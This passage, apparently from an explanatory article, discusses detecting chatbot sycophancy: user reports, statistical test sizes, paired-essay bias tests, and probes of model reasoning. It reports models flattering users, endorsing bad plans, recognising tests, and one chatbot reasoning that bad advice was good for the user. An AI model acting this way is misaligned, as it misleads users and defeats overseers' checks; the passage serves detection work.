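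Users caught the flattery as quickly as they did because it was crude. If crude flattery prompts 5,000 posts, a subtler kind that users notice a hundredth as often would prompt only 50, which could easily be lost among everyday complaints. OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes that its evaluations miss, but this works only if somebody notices the changes. Most students in the programming experiment saw no difference between a chatbot that corrected them and one that endorsed their mistakes.

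Deliberate tests can find a problem before users complain, but they need to be much larger to detect small changes. Suppose the old version endorses bad plans 20% of the time. If a new version does so 40% of the time, about 80 test prompts per version give an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual statistical threshold. If the new rate is 22%, the same chance of detection requires about 6,500 prompts per version. At ChatGPT's scale, an increase of two percentage points would affect a great many people, but a small team trying out the model by hand would almost certainly miss it.

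Developers can also use Goedecke's trick to test a model for bias. They can give it the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. A consistent difference shows bias, even if both reviews seem honest and no grader could say which was right. Sharma and colleagues used a version of this test in 2023.

Developers can also train probes to detect flattery in a model's internal activity, or use other models to read its written reasoning. These methods should make sycophancy harder to keep hidden. They are less reliable when a model detects that it is being tested, or when its reasoning sincerely presents bad advice as good for the user. The chatbot trained on simulated users almost always reasoned in this second way.
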